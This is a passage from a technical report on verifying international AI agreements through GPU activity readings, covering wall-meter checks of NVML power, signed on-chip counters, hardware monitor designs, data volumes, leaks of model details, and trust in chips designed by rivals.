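An outside meter can also test the chip's own power reading. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer with one RTX 5080, a consumer GPU, into a household smart plug that measures power. Over 49 runs, they collected 13,571 pairs of NVML and plug readings, with the two readings in each pair taken within half a second of each other.

The plug measured the whole computer, so its readings were higher. When the computer was idle, it drew 48 watts, of which NVML attributed 22 to the GPU. For the 13 undisguised workloads, the best-fitting line was:

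wall power ≈ 0.97 × NVML power + 76 watts

The slope suggests that NVML tracked changes in the GPU's power well. A slope slightly above 1 would have been less surprising, because power supplies lose some energy as heat. Noise or small timing differences may have lowered the slope.

The typical error was 38 watts, so the comparison could reliably expose only false reports that are large relative to that error. If NVML reports 100 watts, the line predicts about 173 watts at the wall. A plug reading of 400 watts would be 227 watts too high, about six times the typical error. An operator who understated the GPU's power by 30 watts could go undetected in any single comparison. Averaging many readings would reduce random errors but not a constant difference between machines.

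Part of a gap between the wall meter's reading and the GPU's reported power can have an innocent cause, because the main processor also draws power. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts in most undisguised runs, compared with 180 to 230 watts in several kinds of disguised training, because the disguises made heavy use of the main processor. NVML does not measure this extra power, so the wall meter provided a clue that the GPU's readings did not. But ordinary programs can also use the main processor heavily, so a verifier would need to know what was normal for each server.

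Nobody falsified the NVML readings in this test, so it shows how closely genuine readings agree with a cheap meter. A verifier can use that to estimate how large a forgery the meter would reveal. In a server with eight GPUs, a single meter could check only their total power, so an operator could still report the wrong power for individual GPUs if the sum was right.

### Readings without an outside check

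Most activity counters have no equivalent of the wall meter. The table compares the main readings with the outside evidence that is available.

| Reading | Outside evidence | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A meter on the supply | Small errors, and how several GPUs share a total |
| Clock speed | Possibly an antenna, but untested for this purpose | The reading itself, for now |
| Memory used | The residency test can show that a large block of memory is available to the verifier | What the rest of the memory contains |
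| Tensor activity | The matrix probe can show that the matrix units have spare capacity | The share of cycles in which they were active |
| Traffic between servers | Network equipment that another party controls | Traffic that stays inside a server |
| DRAM activity, and bytes read and written | None that measures it directly | The amount of traffic and its direction |

Memory traffic is the hardest to check. A verifier can clamp a probe around a power cable or tap a network link, but traffic to high-bandwidth memory never leaves the accelerator's package.

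Total power is a poor measure of memory traffic. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests of matrix multiplication, energy per operation changed by only about 4% depending on whether the data stayed in the chip's cache or had to stream through it, while the choice of number format changed it more than 13-fold. Programs limited by memory would probably show a larger effect, but the verifier would still have to know the other factors, such as number format, before using power to estimate traffic.

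The drop in current during an optimizer update is an indirect sign that the GPU is waiting for memory. The verifier cannot use it to count bytes or separate reads from writes. If an operator changed a record of heavy writes into one of heavy reads, to make optimizer updates look like decode, the verifier could not directly disprove the record with a supply meter.

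## What hardware-rooted collection would require

No outside instrument can count the bytes that move between a GPU and its own memory, so a verifier can trust the count only if the chip protects it from the operator. Rahman and Tajdari list three things the hardware must provide before a regulator could use their classifier on an operator. First, the monitor must read the counters through a path that the operator cannot tamper with. Second, the readings must reach the verifier over an authenticated channel, signed with a key inside the hardware. Third, the monitoring software must pass a check when it starts, so that the operator cannot swap in a version that labels everything as inference.

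O'Gara and colleagues describe many of the parts that could meet these requirements. Together, the two accounts suggest a design with six steps.

| Step | Attack it stops | What the verifier must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Count events in hardware that host software cannot write to | Resetting or changing the count on the chip | The circuit, and the companies that designed and made it |
| Add a time and a sequence number | Deleting or reordering records | The chip's clock, and memory that survives a power cut |
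| Add a fresh challenge from the verifier | Replaying old records | That nobody can predict the challenge |
| Sign the record with a key that never leaves the chip | Changing the record in the driver or on the network | That nobody has copied the key, and that the true count reached the signing circuit |
| Store or send the records and look for gaps | Hiding a period of work | That inspections or penalties follow when records are missing |
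| Check the software that interprets the records | Replacing the classifier with a lenient one | Whoever approves the classifier |

### From a count to a signed record

O'Gara and colleagues use the term "secure meter" for a counter that the chip's user cannot reset. They suggest metering arithmetic operations, matrix-unit use, and data moved to memory or off the chip. The totals should also persist through a loss of power, unlike the running totals in NVIDIA's current software, which return to zero after a reboot.

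A secure meter needs a counter large enough not to overflow. A 32-bit counter of clock cycles on an H100 running at 1,980 MHz would overflow after about 2.2 seconds, but a 64-bit counter would last almost 300 years. Flash memory can keep the total while the power is off, but it writes slowly and wears out. Saving the total every second would take 31.5 million writes a year, compared with 8,760 for hourly saves. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest saving hourly and adding a capacitor with enough energy for one last save when the power fails.

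The sequence number rises by one with each record, so any deletion leaves a gap. The challenge is a random number from the verifier that the chip must include in its next record, so the operator cannot prepare that record in advance. If the verifier sends a challenge at 9:00 and receives the signed record at 9:01, the chip must have signed it during that minute, whatever its own clock shows.

This exchange needs a connection between the chip and the verifier. O'Gara and colleagues note that many leading developers want to isolate their clusters from outside networks for security. Inspectors might then have to deliver challenges and collect records in person. Between visits, the verifier would depend on the chip's clock.

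To sign records, the chip generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and releases the public one, which the verifier uses to check signatures. A small, separate security module is a good place for the private key because a simple component has fewer hidden flaws. But if the driver read the counter and passed the number to the module, the module would put a valid signature on it even if the driver had changed it. The count therefore has to reach the signing circuit without leaving protected hardware.

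Each H100 already uses a unique signing key for attestation. *Penrose* (McDougall, Davies and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the chip could also sign its performance counters. NVIDIA's attestation reports contain no activity readings, so this would probably require new firmware that passes the counts to the signing hardware.

Running totals limit what an operator gains by withholding records, because the verifier can still calculate the chip's average activity over the gap.

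The last step, checking the classifier, matters only if the classifier runs on the operator's hardware. A verifier that receives the signed readings can instead run the classifier on its own computer.

With the whole chain in place, Rahman and Tajdari's detection rates would apply to operators as well as tenants. Training disguised well enough to fool their classifier would still go undetected, because the chip would be signing accurate readings of it.

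### Two designs for counting inside the chip

Two research groups have designed circuits that could do the counting, although neither was trying to detect training. Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed *ShadowScope* to catch attackers who hijack a GPU program, for example by making a neural network skip a layer. They first tried NVIDIA's profiling software, but it read the counters too slowly. Some short kernels produced fewer than 20 readings, and the false-alarm rate for one program with such kernels reached 25%.

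ShadowScope+, the hardware version of ShadowScope, puts a monitoring unit with eight 32-bit counters in every SM. At the end of each sampling window, the unit adds a timestamp and sends a 36-byte record across the chip's internal network to a validator. The validator adds up the records from all the SMs and compares the totals with those from a trusted run. If the totals differ too much, the validator signals the GPU to stop the kernel. The counts reach the validator without passing through the driver, as a protected read path requires.

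In *IPU*, McDougall, Wadle and colleagues (2025) propose a more flexible design called an introspection unit. This tiny programmable processor sits beside one part of a chip and receives up to 32 of its internal signals, which it can observe but not change. Engineers can load a new measurement program at any time after manufacture, as long as the program has an approved signature.

In the GPU test, the unit checked in every clock cycle whether the general lanes, the matrix units and the nearby memory system were active. It reported three totals every 256 cycles.

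| | ShadowScope+ | Introspection unit in each SM |
|---|---|---|
| Stage reached | Simulation of a 15-SM GPU, with circuit estimates for area and power | Detailed circuit design and GPU simulation |
| Chip area | 0.03% of the GPU | 0.6% of each SM |
| Power | 0.28% more dynamic power and 0.13% more static power | 4.7 milliwatts per SM, or about 0.5% |
| Slowdown | 4.6% on average, 9.2% at worst | None intended, but the researchers left interference from output traffic for future work |

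Neither group built a chip. ShadowScope+'s figures come from a model of the GTX 480, a consumer card from 2010, and may not apply to an H100 with 132 SMs. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a 4.6% slowdown would lose as much computing as removing 4,600 of them. But the slowdown comes mainly from sending frequent samples and loading the trusted reference data, so a monitor that sent one record a second and needed no reference data would probably slow the GPU much less.

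Both designs also assume a more cooperative operator than a treaty verifier could. Almusaddar and colleagues assume the attacker is a remote user who cannot tamper with the counters. The designers of the introspection units expect vendors to disable the units in untrusted deployments. The cost estimates are too low for a complete system because they leave out the secure clock, the signing of readings and protection against physical attack.

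### How much data the readings produce

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine readings a second. At 4 bytes each, that is 36 bytes per chip per second. For 100,000 chips, the total is:

36 × 100,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 311 GB a day

That is 3.6 MB a second, which many home internet connections could carry. But signatures can take more space than the readings. A signature from the type of key in the H100 takes 96 bytes, and the time, sequence number and challenge might add 48 more.

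| Readings | Signatures | Data per day from 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One set a second | None | 311 GB |
| One set a second | One a second | 1.56 TB |
| One set a second | One a minute | 332 GB |
| 1,000 sets a second | One a minute | 311 TB |

With one set of readings a second, signing once a minute is better. It delays the evidence by at most a minute, which hardly matters for training runs that last weeks.

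Sampling speed has a much larger effect. In the GPU test, the introspection units' raw output would be about 1.7 GB a second for one GPU, or 147 TB a day. That is over 470 times as much as the one-second readings from all 100,000 chips. Fast measurements are practical only if the chip summarizes them before sending data.

### Which counters to include

O'Gara and colleagues cite Petrie's argument that a chip that meters only one thing should meter clock cycles. Cycles are fairly easy to count, hard to tamper with and roughly proportional to the amount of computation. Counting them would suit a limit on total use, but it cannot distinguish training from inference because both use cycles.

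A chip designer who started afresh could choose more informative readings than Rahman and Tajdari's nine for the same amount of data:

- cycles in which the matrix units worked on floating-point numbers, and cycles in which they worked on integers
- data read from main memory, and data written to it
- data sent to other GPUs, and data received from them
- data exchanged with the host
- total clock cycles
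- energy used

This set would separate reads from writes, which would help distinguish an optimizer update from decode. It would also include the link traffic that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could not measure directly. Researchers would have to train and test a new classifier on it, so the published accuracy figures would not apply.

The optimizer update is still hard to see at one reading a second because, in the earlier H100 example, it lasts 10 milliseconds in a step of about a second. Sending 1,000 readings a second would reveal it but would generate 311 TB of data a day. Alternatively, the chip could take the fast readings itself and send a summary.

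For example, the chip could rate memory writes and matrix-unit activity every millisecond, each on a four-level scale, and count how many milliseconds in each second fell into each of the 16 combinations. About 10 of the 1,000 milliseconds in each training step would show heavy writes and idle matrix units. The sixteen 2-byte counts would add 32 bytes a second per chip, bringing the total for 100,000 chips to about 590 GB a day before signatures.

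When eight GPUs divide the optimizer's work, the update lasts only about a millisecond. The chip would need to sample perhaps ten times as fast, but the summary would stay the same size. An introspection unit might be able to run this kind of program. The result would still need interpretation, since copying data within memory, like an optimizer update, produces heavy writes while the matrix units are idle.

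### What the readings reveal about a model

Readings that contain no code, weights or training data can reveal a good deal about a model. In *InferNet*, Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues (2026) identified which neural network a GPU was running from a summary of the GPU's activity. The summary listed the kernels that ran, how long they took, and measurements such as memory use, clock speed and power.

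With a complete summary, the software picked the correct architecture from 90 candidates every time. It was almost as accurate with just the three most useful kernel features. Its accuracy fell to 75% in tests across different GPUs.

The risk from Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings is lower than these results suggest, because those readings do not include kernel names. The software also chose from a list of known architectures, so it could not have described a secret new one. But there are other ways to learn about a model besides kernel names.

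The readings that would best reveal training would also expose commercially valuable details. An optimizer update with AdamW moves about 30 bytes per parameter. A verifier who saw 30 GB move during each update could infer that the model had about 1 billion parameters. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the verifier could then estimate the number of tokens in each step from the number of operations. The records would also show when a run began, how many chips it used and how often it failed.

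O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaks could speed up an AI race because developers would learn from their rivals' advances. Even the fear of leaks might make developers hurry to stay ahead. Military users would have further reasons to object. The Clipper chip is a discouraging precedent. The US National Security Agency developed it in the 1990s to give government agencies access to encrypted voice calls, but privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use.

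### Three ways to reduce the leak

The simplest remedy is to send less detail, such as hourly totals. These would hide the size of each optimizer update and the number of tokens per step, and would still support a limit on total computation. But they would remove most of the patterns that a classifier needs.

A second remedy is to run the classifier on the chip, or in a protected module beside it, and send the verifier only a signed label such as "training" or "not training" for each window. Rahman and Tajdari's third requirement then becomes essential, because a verifier who cannot see the readings has no other way to notice a modified classifier.

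False alarms would be harder to resolve, because an inspector with only a label could not tell why the classifier had flagged a window. The chip could keep the detailed readings in encrypted storage and release them only after an alarm, under rules both sides had agreed on. The operator would also have the classifier in its own building. An operator who could see the labels could try disguises until one worked, which would make white-box evasion easier.

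Aggregation is the third remedy. McDougall, Davies and colleagues designed Penrose so that a chip company could learn how customers use its GPUs without learning what any one customer runs. Software on each GPU profiles one kernel in 10,000 and sorts the results into histograms. It encrypts the histograms and sends them through an anonymity network to a separate server, which adds them up. The encryption allows addition without decryption:

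Enc(*a*) × Enc(*b*) = Enc(*a* + *b*)

The server multiplies encrypted counts without being able to read them, and only the chip company can decrypt the totals.

The system slowed 154 applications on an A100 by an average of 0.045%, and by 7% at worst. McDougall and colleagues tested data collection on 32 A100s and simulated a deployment of 100,000 GPUs, in which the server would cost about 6 cents per GPU per year. The sampled histograms had an average error of 1.12% compared with complete profiles.

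Penrose's privacy protections make it a poor match for verification because they hide who ran each program, which a verifier needs to know. Penrose also assumes that the chip company and the server's operator follow the rules and do not collude, and its basic design does not stop a dishonest user from submitting false data.

A treaty could adapt the idea by adding up signed readings from all the chips in a declared data center. The verifier would learn the site's total computation and memory traffic but nothing about individual chips. This might be enough to enforce a ceiling on total use, but it would be much less useful for finding 500 GPUs training among 10,000 serving customers. On-chip classification suits that task better, as long as both sides can trust the chip.

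### Trusting a chip that a rival designed

Under a treaty, at least one side would probably have to rely on signatures from chips that the other side's companies designed. The designer could have kept copies of the private keys or added a hidden way to falsify the counts. Modern chips are so complex that even experts may struggle to find a hidden circuit.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this reliance. Chips could generate their own keys, so that the manufacturer never has them. Designers could publish how the monitoring mechanism works and keep its trusted part small enough to prove certain properties of it mathematically. The two sides could also take apart randomly chosen chips, though this would destroy them and might miss a well-hidden change.

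Each firmware update would raise the question of whether the monitoring mechanism can still be trusted. Under one of O'Gara and colleagues' proposals, a chip would reject any update to the mechanism unless several international parties had approved it. This would prevent a vendor from quietly weakening the mechanism under government pressure, but it would also let any party with a veto block an urgent security fix.

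Physical attacks are harder to defend against, because current protections are not designed to stop an owner who can work on the hardware unsupervised. O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures with a fine electrical mesh that detects intrusion and erases the keys. The enclosure would have to let out hundreds of watts of heat per chip, and it would make repairs harder. Even if each enclosure wrongly reported tampering only once in 100 years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have almost three false reports a day.

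An agreement would also have to cover accelerators from many companies. NVIDIA leads the market, but Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others are designing their own chips. Chips from different makers do not all count the same events, so the agreement should define physical quantities, such as bytes written to memory, rather than name particular counters. A company that designs the chips it operates would be signing its own evidence, so outside inspectors would need to examine its designs.

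A registry of public keys would give the verifier a list of chips that should be reporting, so the verifier could notice if one stopped. It would not reveal chips that were never registered. The factory may be the best place to prevent such omissions, because a few companies make most advanced chips and inspectors could compare the number each factory shipped with the number in the registry. This would work for new chips but would not find those already sold.

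### Retrofits, enclosures and new chips

O'Gara and colleagues favor mechanisms that vendors could add to existing accelerators, because every year of delay adds to the stock of chips without them. They warn that significant changes to a chip's design could take several years to reach production, and they assume that accelerators currently last around three years. If a new design took three years and operators kept buying the old one until then, most of the unprotected chips would still be in use when the new design arrived, and some would remain in use for about three more years.

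A firmware update would be the least disruptive retrofit. On an H100, NVIDIA would have to stop the host from resetting the counters, collect the readings in firmware and sign them with the chip's existing key. It would also have to make activity readings available when confidential computing is on. NVIDIA would need to confirm whether the hardware allows all of this. An update would add no protection against someone who opens the chip.

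*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on dedicated hardware. It proposes a secure enclosure and a separate processor that monitors the accelerator and checks whether it follows agreed rules. The options range from firmware changes to custom hardware with direct access to the data entering and leaving the accelerator. Custom hardware could give stronger evidence than a firmware update because it would depend less on data reported by the accelerator itself.

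*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification, to avoid relying on any one mechanism. The layers include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices, and measures that depend on people, such as whistleblower programs. A firmware retrofit would then not have to withstand every attack, because an operator who defeated it would still have to get past the other layers.

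These positions are compatible if governments treat them as stages. Firmware could provide some signed readings from existing chips, outside sensors could check them, and enclosures or new designs could follow. The danger is that governments will accept the firmware stage as sufficient because it is cheap and already in place.

### Products and laws

Companies already sell some of the necessary parts. Intel On Demand, for example, requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain processor functions, which shows that a chip can enforce a vendor's rules after sale. However, Intel On Demand does not report what the processor is computing.

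In December 2025, NVIDIA announced optional software for monitoring large fleets of GPUs. Customers install an agent on their own servers, and it sends readings such as utilization and power to a central dashboard. This could make collection easier for a verifier. But the agent receives its readings through software that the operator controls, so the chip would still need to sign them before they reach that software.

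Signed measurements could be used under rules that require companies to report large training runs, such as those in the European Union's AI Act. O'Gara and colleagues mention the Act for this reason. However, a company can comply by calculating its own total, and the Act does not require the chip to sign it.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is closer to a hardware requirement. In its original form, it would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported, but would not require them to report their activity. Both the bill and NVIDIA's software may have changed since 2025.

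Location checks could still make signed activity readings easier to add. In the method O'Gara and colleagues describe, a server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server uses the delay to estimate how far away the chip is. A chip that can do this already has a protected key and a way to answer fresh challenges. To sign activity readings as well, it would need secure meters and a protected connection from them to the key.
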